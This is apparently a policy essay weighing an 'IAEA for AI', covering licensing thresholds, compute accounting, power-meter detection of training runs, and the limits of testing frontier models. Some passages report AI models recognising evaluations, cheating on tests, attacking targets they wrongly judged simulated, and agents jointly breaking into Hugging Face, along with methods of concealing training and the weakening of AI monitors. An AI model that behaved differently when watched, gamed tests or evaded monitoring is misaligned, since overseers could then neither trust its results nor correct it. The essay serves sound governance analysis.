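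Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, that a developer should need a national licence to train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. The international organisation would require these licences, and national authorities would issue them.

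They raise a serious objection to the kind of access Accascina wants. If international staff scrutinised the most advanced companies, they could learn how those companies design and train their models, and this knowledge would probably spread. A rival state might join the organisation to obtain it. National regulators already supervise companies in other sensitive industries, so leaving the work to them should worry governments less.

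The strength of this objection to Accascina's unit depends on what its testers would see. Testers who only question a model learn little about how to build one, and Trager and colleagues accept that some safety tests require little secret knowledge. Testers who examined a training run, as Accascina eventually wants them to, would learn much more. Less intrusive testing would protect secrets better but give the other 191 countries less assurance.

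A country without the staff to regulate AI could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Peru, for example, could ask it to monitor a Peruvian developer, but for an American model Peru would have to rely on the organisation's opinion of the American regulator, which is less direct assurance than Accascina has in mind.

Trager and colleagues were also unsure that the organisation belonged in the UN. The five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ. One alternative was an independent non-profit modelled on ICANN, the internet body that Accascina had a small part in creating.

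No International AI Organization exists. The proposal for one assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have proper domestic regulation for it to audit. The European Union now has some, but the American rules for releasing frontier models are secret. An auditor would need to read them to certify that they met an international standard.

### Market approval and common tests

A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency in 2024, proposes an International Data-Based Systems Agency within the UN ("data-based systems" is the brief's preferred name for AI). The agency would approve products for the market and set and monitor standards based on human rights. The brief rejects ICAO as a model, arguing that aviation is a self-contained industry while AI cuts across all industries. It also rejects the IPCC, because a panel of experts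 has no legal authority.

The disagreement with Trager and colleagues over ICAO is partly about scope. They concentrate on frontier models, which a few companies make and a regulator can identify fairly easily. The T20 Brasil brief covers nearly everything that runs on data, and proposes that the same agency promote data sharing, development and greener technology. Worldwide market approval would be an enormous task even for a well-funded agency, and every government would have to give up the final say over which AI products its people may buy. Even the European Commission does not approve general-purpose models before release. The only reasons the brief's recommendations give for governments to accept this are the seriousness of the danger and the IAEA's example.

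The G20 did not create the agency. A year later the General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue. This is close to the outcome the brief had warned against, in which people hold discussions that do not affect the technology's development.

In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation made a more cautious proposal in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They wanted the Dialogue to produce a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework with common tests, shared categories of risk, thresholds for what companies must disclose, and minimum requirements for transparency. The Panel and national regulators would develop it together, and the UN would not have to test any models itself.

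Common tests would let a government compare results from London with those from Washington, and could later become the standard for certification. They would not by themselves give anyone access to a laboratory. Camelli and de Mooij recognise that access depends on the companies' cooperation. They also count on the Panel to define testing protocols and recommend benchmarks, which stretches its mandate to summarise existing research.

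The evaluation framework was to be one of six annexes to a Global AI Governance Roadmap, which governments would negotiate over about two years. This was ambitious for a forum that does not negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Hickok and colleagues report that Guterres announced initiatives on child safety, capacity-building, funding and environmental transparency at the July session, but they do not list an evaluation framework. Camelli and de Mooij had expected most of the detailed drafting to follow the first session, so the idea could still return in New York in May 2027.

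### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want governments to ban the most advanced AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They do not expect anyone to learn how to control superintelligence in time, so they see little use in an agency that sets safety standards for building it.

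Their draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, where Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would therefore need access to data centres in every participating country, and governments would need laws to make companies comply.

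DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. A limit on computing would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 4 × 10²⁴ operations today would need about 0.4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is within the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

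The United States and China would initially make up the council that runs the agreement, though it could admit others. Both would keep the right to gather their own evidence, because neither would trust an international body's findings on the other's compliance. If the treaty worked, it would protect the other 191 countries from a danger they could do little about alone. It would do much less to address Accascina's complaint that Washington makes decisions for everyone, since the main change would be to give China a say as well.

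*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for such agreements. START had a 15-year term, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An exit clause like START's might give the remaining parties to an AI agreement very little time to respond.

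Governments have not adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues said from the start that the political will for it did not exist. They suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, then adding the restrictions in stages.

### Testing without a rule

In PassBlue, Accascina proposes starting with evaluation by consent and points to IAEA safeguards for the longer term. He does not explain how the first would lead to the second, and the evaluation unit could test models for decades without becoming an inspectorate.

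Suppose the unit finds that a new model would give a novice a lot of help making a dangerous virus. It tells the company, which adds a filter the unit considers weak and releases the model anyway. The company has broken no promise, so there is no violation to report. By contrast, if IAEA inspectors found that Japan had diverted plutonium, Japan would have broken a treaty, and the agency's Board would have to tell the Security Council.

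Research on how to verify an AI treaty depends on states having agreed to specific limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines restricted research as whatever an international agreement prohibits, and leaves the choice of prohibitions to others. Until those are chosen, inspectors can observe researchers at work but cannot determine whether anyone is violating the agreement.

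Accascina expects companies to value UN testing as a credential. Without a pass mark, though, a company could advertise that the UN had tested its model, whatever the tests found. The unit could prevent this by publishing its results, but then fewer companies might volunteer.

There is still a reasonable case for starting a unit before it has a rule to enforce. Governments cannot write a sensible limit on dangerous abilities until someone can measure them, and nobody can yet say reliably how much computing produces a dangerous model. A unit that began now would have trained staff and working relationships with the laboratories by the time governments were ready to negotiate. The IAEA's history partly supports this, since the agency operated for years before the treaty that made it important. Scher and colleagues want a ban, but even they would begin with something much milder.

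The IAEA has always required countries that receive nuclear material through it to accept safeguards. Its early inspectors had little to do, but they were checking promises that countries had made in exchange for the material. Accascina's unit would have no such promises to check and nothing comparable to offer in exchange for them.

Voluntary testing also lets companies choose what to submit. A laboratory that expected an embarrassing result could withhold its model from the unit or end the agreement. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if countries were asked to volunteer their chips for monitoring, some would refuse, and those that took part would suspect each other of hiding chips. A UN report would reassure people mainly about the models that companies had chosen to submit.

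Accascina warns that early arrangements tend to last. He is referring to deals between laboratories and their host governments, but the warning could apply equally to a voluntary UN unit, which is another reason to worry about such a unit. Governments that did not want a binding agreement could cite it as proof that the UN was already dealing with the problem.

His later proposal to copy the WHO's prequalification scheme would partly fix this, because governments could refuse to buy a model that failed. His evaluators would then also be certifying models, so they would need a pass mark. Common tests like those Camelli and de Mooij propose could help governments agree on one, though probably not quickly.

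In the meantime, the unit could check whether a company had kept to the danger threshold it sets for itself. This would be a modest form of verification and would need no treaty. The company could still relax the threshold before its next model reached that level, but if it had published the old threshold, anyone could see the change.

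## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

The IAEA's inspections depend on the properties of nuclear material. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce because making them takes large industrial plants, and few sites handle them in quantity. They are physical, so inspectors can lock them in sealed containers. Two inspectors with good instruments will get nearly the same measurement. The material also cannot be copied. If AI lacks these properties, an agency with the IAEA's statute and Board could still be unable to do its job.

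*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many express doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, often because software is harder to monitor than a tangible material. But some of the things an AI inspector might track are much more like plutonium than others.

| | Plutonium | Model weights | AI chips | Large data centres | Staff knowledge |
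|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | Yes | Only while secret | Yes, at the top end | Yes | Somewhat |
| Physical? | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measurable? | By mass | By file size, which reveals little | By number and speed | By power use | No |
| Hard to copy? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| At few sites? | Yes | Until release or theft | Few makers, many owners | Yes | Few employers, but people move |

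### Weights, chips, buildings and people

Weights, the trained parameters of a model, fit the comparison with nuclear material worst. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of a two-terabyte drive as $90. That drive would hold 14 copies of the model, or one copy of a model ten times larger.

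Material accountancy also depends on theft leaving a shortage, such as 8 kg less plutonium in a plant after someone takes 8 kg. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

Chips fit the comparison with nuclear material much better. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", because chips are physical and come from a centralised supply chain, and because the amount of computing largely determines what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (a government can keep it from someone), which data and algorithms mostly are not.

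In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues propose monitoring computing power with the IAEA's mixture of inspections, cameras, satellite images, accounts and environmental sampling. Most of these methods could work for chips, but environmental sampling could not. Inspectors in North Korea learned about past plutonium production from the traces it had left, but chips are not radioactive and leave no such traces in a building after they are removed.

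Chips also have many more innocent uses than nuclear material. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material or even the tools for making DNA. An inspector who finds undeclared weapons-grade uranium has good reason to suspect a weapons programme, whereas 5,000 undeclared chips may be used for climate research.

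The comparison with nuclear material is weakest on the question of how much is dangerous. Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its benchmark. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as training methods improve.

Large data centres are easy to find, but finding out what the chips inside are doing is much harder. The centres often have their own electrical substation or stand next to a power plant, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared ones by their heat.

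Inspectors cannot seal or weigh knowledge, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Staff would be more useful to inspectors as witnesses. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. Neither measure needs new technology, and the IAEA already interviews scientists. How well these measures would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer or government.

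Supporters of an agency do not always take these differences seriously enough. T20 Brasil's brief acknowledges that AI is intangible but claims this would let an agency monitor it and intervene, without explaining how. Baker made a better case in an earlier study, which Hatz summarises. He argued that verifying AI agreements might become no harder than problems nuclear arms control has already solved, if inspectors concentrate on chips and researchers develop the methods in time.

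### Kozyulin's objection

Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because nobody could control the technology's spread. In comments published on 5 October in the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable but verifying one was "technically practically impossible". He said that advanced work may be secret and that AI has a great many users, often has both civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

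I think no agency could track every copy of every finished AI model across phones, factories and armies. A comprehensive ban would require something like that, but Accascina is not asking for a ban. He wants the UN to examine a small number of models at the companies that make them.

The spread that worries Kozyulin also happens mostly after training. Training one of the strongest models still takes thousands of specialised chips, usually for months, and Baker and colleagues describe such projects as billion-dollar industrial undertakings. They say this remained true even after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much could be done with less. Few companies and countries have that much computing power, so inspectors could watch the places where the strongest models are trained without having to trace every copy.

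Some verification would not require inspectors to enter a site. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence. Governments could count large data centres in a similar way. He thinks any on-site inspections should cover only the largest clusters and protect trade secrets.

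Kozyulin's point about secrecy is harder to answer. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and is producing a lot of heat, but it cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. To find that out, an inspector needs the operator's cooperation or measurements that the operator cannot falsify.

The reply to Kozyulin will also get weaker over time, since better chips and methods let people train equally capable models at smaller sites. Baker and colleagues accept this, and think that preventing a particular capability indefinitely is probably not viable. They see verification as a way to oversee the frontier, so that people can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they become common.

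### Accounting for computing power

The nearest AI equivalent of nuclear material accountancy is accounting for computing power. Baker and colleagues adapted it from the IAEA's approach of checking whether a country's declarations are correct and complete. Companies would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they used them for. An inspector would then check that the declared work took place and complied with the rules, that the declared clusters ran nothing else, and that there were no undeclared clusters.

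The basic sum is simple:

*computing unaccounted for = computing the chips performed − declared computing that the inspector has confirmed*

Unlike plutonium, computing leaves no stock to measure afterwards, so an inspector has to record it as it happens or reconstruct it later. Electricity meters on the servers could show how many hours the chips ran. The inspector would then estimate how many operations the chips performed, and the operator would have to show workloads that add up to about that number.

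To check that the declared work was genuine, the inspector could rerun small parts of it and compare the results. This would require using the company's most valuable secrets, including its models, data and code. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it on a small cluster that both sides have secured and that would release only a very short answer, such as whether the company had complied. In a related pilot, AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations using security features built into chips.

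Inspectors could not yet rely on such a system against a determined government. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. If work began now, enough meters would be in use some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

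Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They agree that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. This makes verification depend more on political will and less on engineering.

Power meters outside the operator's control may be one of the more practical tools for detecting when chips are training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a lighter phase in which they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips answering users' questions have no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

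In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for a whole facility. When the operator didn't try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms daily. Combining a whole day's readings worked better, catching at least 87% of runs with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, even against the best concealment they tried. In small-scale training, that concealment also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result.

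These numbers come from simulated data, and the meter detects the rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a real chip, an NVIDIA H200, and could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy using 930 five-second recordings of its power use. But they used a very fast probe on a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that inspectors would rarely get such close access. The field is also small. Baker and Kulp wrote the 2025 study together, and each then helped write one of these two papers, so I would want other groups to test the methods at a working data centre.

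### A worked example

Suppose an inspector confirms that a company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips averaged 40% of that.

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations*

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold for frontier models is 10²⁶. If all this computing went into one model, the total would be about 31 times the European threshold and three times the Californian one. The cluster would have passed the European threshold in just under three days and the Californian one in 29.

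The inspector would learn from this that the company had the means to train a frontier model. If the company had declared only one run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have to explain the other 2.6 × 10²⁶. Governments now mostly have to take a company's word for such figures. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

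Computing accounts would also cover models that a company never releases, such as the internal one that mainly drove the Hugging Face break-in.

The result depends heavily on the 40% rate of use. At full speed, these chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so each percentage point represents 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the true rate was 45%, the inspector would have missed 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. To avoid missing 10²⁵ operations, the inspector would need to know the rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. The IAEA has the same problem at Rokkasho, where a small percentage error can amount to a large quantity of plutonium.

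Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the chips were used very efficiently, which would leave an operator less room to hide computing. But an honest, inefficient company might then be unable to account for computing it never did. They propose giving such companies technical help, though this could mean teaching a rival how to run its data centres better.

Even if the computing used to train a model could be measured exactly, a fixed threshold would eventually miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained with just over 3 × 10²⁶ operations could be matched two years later with about 3.5 × 10²⁵, which is well below California's threshold, and four years later with an amount below the EU's as well. The threshold would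 also cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, because the computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari.

Training after the main run is another gap. Fine-tuning a finished model, or training it on another model's outputs, may greatly change its abilities while adding little to the total computation. Work spread over many sites or cloud providers is also hard to add up, since each provider sees only its own share. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips over several months, which spares universities and small companies from inspection, but they acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

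The total also cannot show whether a model would help someone make a virus. Two companies could each use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and their accounts would look identical even if only one company's model was good at biology. Someone would have to test the models to tell them apart.

### When test results mislead

Accascina proposes testing, for which the nuclear comparison offers little help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of fissile material, but that no equivalent methods exist for measuring AI capabilities. Without them, it warns, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution but lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA work.

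If a model completes a task in a test, the tester has good evidence that it can do that task. Failure is less informative, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have performed below its ability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that some models were trained on the answers, so a good score may only show that they memorised them. Many older tests are also now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

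The Panel also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Weighing plutonium does not change its mass, but a tester cannot assume that a model which suspects a test will behave as it would elsewhere.

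A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same way regardless, so the 96% is easy to over-interpret. Anthropic's own measure is narrower. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators who examined the model's internal workings could connect its awareness of a test to a particular choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

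cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a fair criticism. An inspector would want to know how much worse the model might behave when it does not suspect a test, and a count of suspicious transcripts does not answer that.

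A model might also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. After the incident in AISI's July tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

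Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. I think this is right, since the model's belief may be mistaken, as it was in July. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model could be well behaved or could have noticed that it is being tested.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. The AI Security Institute has found models cheating in its tests, and it treats the number of cases it detected as a minimum because its monitoring may have missed some. An evaluator therefore has to check how the model got its answers as well as whether they were correct.

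Companies cannot simply promise that monitoring an AI system in use will catch whatever the tests missed. They typically have a second AI system review the first one's actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them. AISI's pre-deployment testing indicates that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### What the evaluator gets to see

An evaluator also depends on the developer for access. Some of the more promising methods examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty or hidden dangers. The Panel notes that independent evaluators can use these methods on closed models only if they get deeper access than they usually have. Without that access, they have to judge a model by its answers, which may be misleading for the reasons above.

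Even with access, the evaluator needs to know that the model under test is the one the company sells. The evaluator could give both the same question and compare the replies, but tiny differences in how computers round numbers can make the same model answer differently on two machines. Baker and colleagues think engineers could solve this with fairly simple methods. Accascina proposes only evaluation, but his unit would also need to do a little verification.

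The Panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, not just the model. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it can send emails and move money. The Panel says that testing one agent alone cannot detect the risks that emerge when several interact. An evaluator who examined a single OpenAI agent, for example, could not have seen the agents working together to break into Hugging Face.

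Testing deployed systems takes much more work than testing a model. One model may be used in thousands of products, each with different tools and users, and most of those products do not exist when evaluators test the model before release. The Panel therefore also recommends measurement after release, using incident reports and anonymised usage data. It adds that developers have no common standard for analysing such data while protecting privacy.

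### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for an inspector. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, it could switch the model off for everyone, but neither a company nor an inspector at its laboratory can recall a model that people have downloaded.

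Open-weight models shorten the time for which inspecting closed models is useful. Evaluators might find that a new closed model is dangerously good at some task, and the company might agree to restrict it. If open-weight models stay three months behind, anyone may soon be able to download a similar model. The three-month gap is an overall figure, so open-weight models could gain a particular ability sooner or later than that. The restriction would still be worthwhile if people used the time to repair software or prepare other defences, as the members of Project Glasswing tried to do.

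Testing before release matters even more for an open-weight model, because it is the last chance to withhold the model. The results would apply only to the original version, not to copies that users have fine-tuned. According to Hatz, researchers who favour controlling chips recognise that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine their approach.

If a model's weights are open, a UN unit could test it as thoroughly as it liked without asking the company. This would solve the problem of access, but the testing would come too late to prevent the release. The Panel also points out that countries can run such models on their own computers, keep sensitive data within their borders and not worry that a foreign company will cut them off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety it is supposed to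 protect.

Training a strong open-weight model still takes a lot of computing power, so an inspector could notice it in the accounts before the model is released. But, as with the IAEA, only governments could act on the warning.

### What an inspector could certify today

In December 2026, an inspector with good access could truthfully certify a few narrow things about a model. The inspector could confirm the model's identity with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The certificate could also list the tests, their dates, the tools the model had and whether its protections were on.

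It could also report results, for example that the model found serious flaws in 30 of 50 programs, that testers spent 500 hours trying and failing to get past its protections against biological misuse, and that it showed signs of recognising a test in most of the conversations. Readers could learn a good deal from these results. The evidence that the model can find software flaws would be the most reliable, provided the testers had ruled out cheating.

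The inspector could repeat the company's figure for the computing used in training and, with access to its records, judge whether the figure was plausible given the company's chips and electricity use. Methods for confirming the figure independently are still in development.

No inspector could certify that the model is safe, that it lacks the abilities it did not show in tests, that the company has no stronger model in-house, or that nobody has copied the weights. The IAEA cannot rule out every hidden site either, but its inspectors can report how much declared plutonium they measured and how large the error might be. AI evaluators cannot give a comparable margin of error when they report finding nothing dangerous.

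The certificate would need an expiry condition as well as a date, because it would no longer describe the product once the company retrained the model, connected it to new tools or loosened its filters.

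## Whether the laboratories, the United States and China would accept it

Even for the narrow certificate that an inspector could sign today, a company has to provide its model and its home government has to allow this. Accascina thinks both would agree out of self-interest. In PassBlue he argues that the laboratories would gain a credential, a defence against critics and relief from fragmented rules. His argument that the rival governments would agree relies on his parallel with the 1950s.

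### What the laboratories would gain

Certification helps a seller most when buyers distrust the seller, and the leading laboratories have found customers abroad without UN certification. Anthropic launched Fable 5 worldwide after tests by two governments, and no other country required a UN certificate as a condition of sale. A UN test would affect revenue only if buyers insisted on it, as Accascina asks governments to do in a later essay.

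In November, Guterres said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because their makers have to answer for what they build, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This supports Accascina's view that outside scrutiny creates trust, but scrutiny in those industries is mandatory. An airline may not fly an uncertified plane, so its passengers don't have to wonder whether the manufacturer agreed to have it tested.

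A company's model can also do badly in a test. If CAISI runs the test, the company can fix the model quietly, but a UN unit answering to 193 governments would face much more pressure to publish the results, and a bad report would reach all of the company's markets at once.

Companies that expect a bad report may stay away, but competition could draw most of the others in through a process economists call unravelling. If a test is cheap and buyers trust it, the company with the safest model takes it first. The next safest follows so that buyers don't mistake its model for a worse one, and so on until only companies with something to hide refuse. This could work for AI if buyers knew which companies had refused and could compare the results. Without a pass mark, though, buyers would have little to compare, and many would probably choose the most capable model anyway.

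The second benefit, a defence against critics, looked weaker after June than Accascina suggests, because Fable 5 went offline even though two governments had tested it. By September, laboratory heads were making part of the critics' case themselves. Altman told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Both promised to slow down if they saw a threat, but ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing development.

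A UN test would satisfy critics who want outsiders to examine the models, but it would not give outsiders the power to stop a release, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants. In June, the month Washington took his company's models offline, he wrote that third-party testing should be mandatory and that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks (Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). These requirements would go much further than a voluntary credential, and a government could enforce them.

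Accascina overstates protection from fragmented rules more than any other benefit. A UN test would replace a national one only if the national authority agreed to accept it. For a company that already has to deal with the European Commission and the American agencies, and will soon have to deal with the auditors in Illinois, the UN would at first be one more evaluator.

If every test takes a company about the same staff time and causes about the same delay, the UN's test adds no net burden once one government accepts it in place of its own. So far no government has offered to do this. The saving could become large if more countries start testing. For example, if 20 more countries decided to test models and 15 of them agreed to rely on the UN's report, the company would face six new tests, five national ones and the UN's, instead of 20.

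In other industries, regulators accept or use assessments made elsewhere. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, obliges countries to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet the common minimum. Many regulators in poorer countries use the WHO's assessment of a medicine to speed up their own decision. Both arrangements depend on prior agreement among regulators, which Accascina's unit would not have when it opened. His third benefit would therefore apply to countries that have not started testing, such as Peru, but mostly not to the governments that the companies deal with now.

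### Secrets and the UN's immunity

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without permission, so a laboratory would worry about theft. But the weights don't have to leave its computers for ordinary testing. The evaluator sends questions over a secure connection and gets answers back, so a thief who broke into the UN's network would find no weights there.

The thief might find a password, which could be nearly as useful for a while. Someone who took over an evaluator's account could use a model with reduced protections to plan a cyberattack until the company noticed. A dishonest evaluator could also collect many answers and use them to train a rival model. A company can reduce both dangers by recording every question, limiting the number of questions, or having the testing done on its own premises. These precautions would slow the work, and the evaluators might not want the company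 to see exactly what they are testing.

Leaks are a bigger problem with the UN than with a private evaluator such as METR. A company normally protects its secrets with a confidentiality agreement and the threat of a lawsuit, but a 1946 convention makes UN officials immune from legal process for what they say and do in their official work. The Secretary-General can waive that immunity, and is supposed to when the immunity would obstruct justice. A company could not force a waiver, so it would have to trust the UN to discipline its own staff.

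Nuclear companies accept a similar risk of leaks from IAEA inspectors, mainly because their governments have promised to admit them. An AI laboratory with no such obligation can weigh that risk against the value of a UN credential, which seems fairly small compared with the value of a model that was very expensive to train.

### What an American company may show to UN staff

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even when it happens inside the United States. When no control applies to a model, companies seem free to invite foreign testers. AISI, which is part of a foreign government, examined Fable 5's protections before the launch.

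An order like that of 12 June would change this immediately. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company would therefore have needed a licence before letting a UN evaluator from Kenya or Brazil use a model the order covered. The Commerce Department could make an exception, as it did for the foreign staff of the institutions it allowed to use Mythos 5.

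Washington would probably object to Chinese or Russian evaluators seeing an unreleased American model, particularly one with its safeguards turned off, and might set conditions on evaluators' nationality. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General is to recruit staff from as many parts of the world as possible, and staff may not take instructions from any government. The UN could assign only evaluators of nationalities Washington accepted to American models, but other members would then reasonably question whether the assurances they received were really the UN's.

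Governments can refuse individual IAEA inspectors too, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. The agency could keep working there because its agreement with Iran still obliged the government to admit others. If a company or the US government rejected an evaluator under a voluntary UN scheme, neither would be obliged to accept a replacement.

Chinese developers could face a similar barrier. China restricts exports of some AI technology and added certain recommendation algorithms to its control list in 2020. Beijing could use such rules to block American evaluators' access to an unreleased model.

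### What the companies have asked for

The companies could have invited UN oversight on 23 September, when France convened a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises what each speaker requested.

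Altman asked for common international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. In Xinhua's account, he did not propose that the UN check this evidence.

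Amodei's position was closer to Accascina's. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. These proposals cover testing and some of what the IAEA does. But he described states doing the assessing and checking, and a network of national institutes could do all of this work.

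Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted more disclosure than the other two. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A UN unit could learn a lot from these without entering a laboratory. He also urged wider use of open-source AI to keep a few companies or countries from controlling the technology. He had a commercial interest as well as a grievance, since his company hosts open models.

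Xinhua named no speaker from Google. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that the most advanced AI would need an international body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects. He was more favorable to the nuclear model than Altman or Amodei were in New York, but he was talking about the future and did not offer the UN access to Google's current models.

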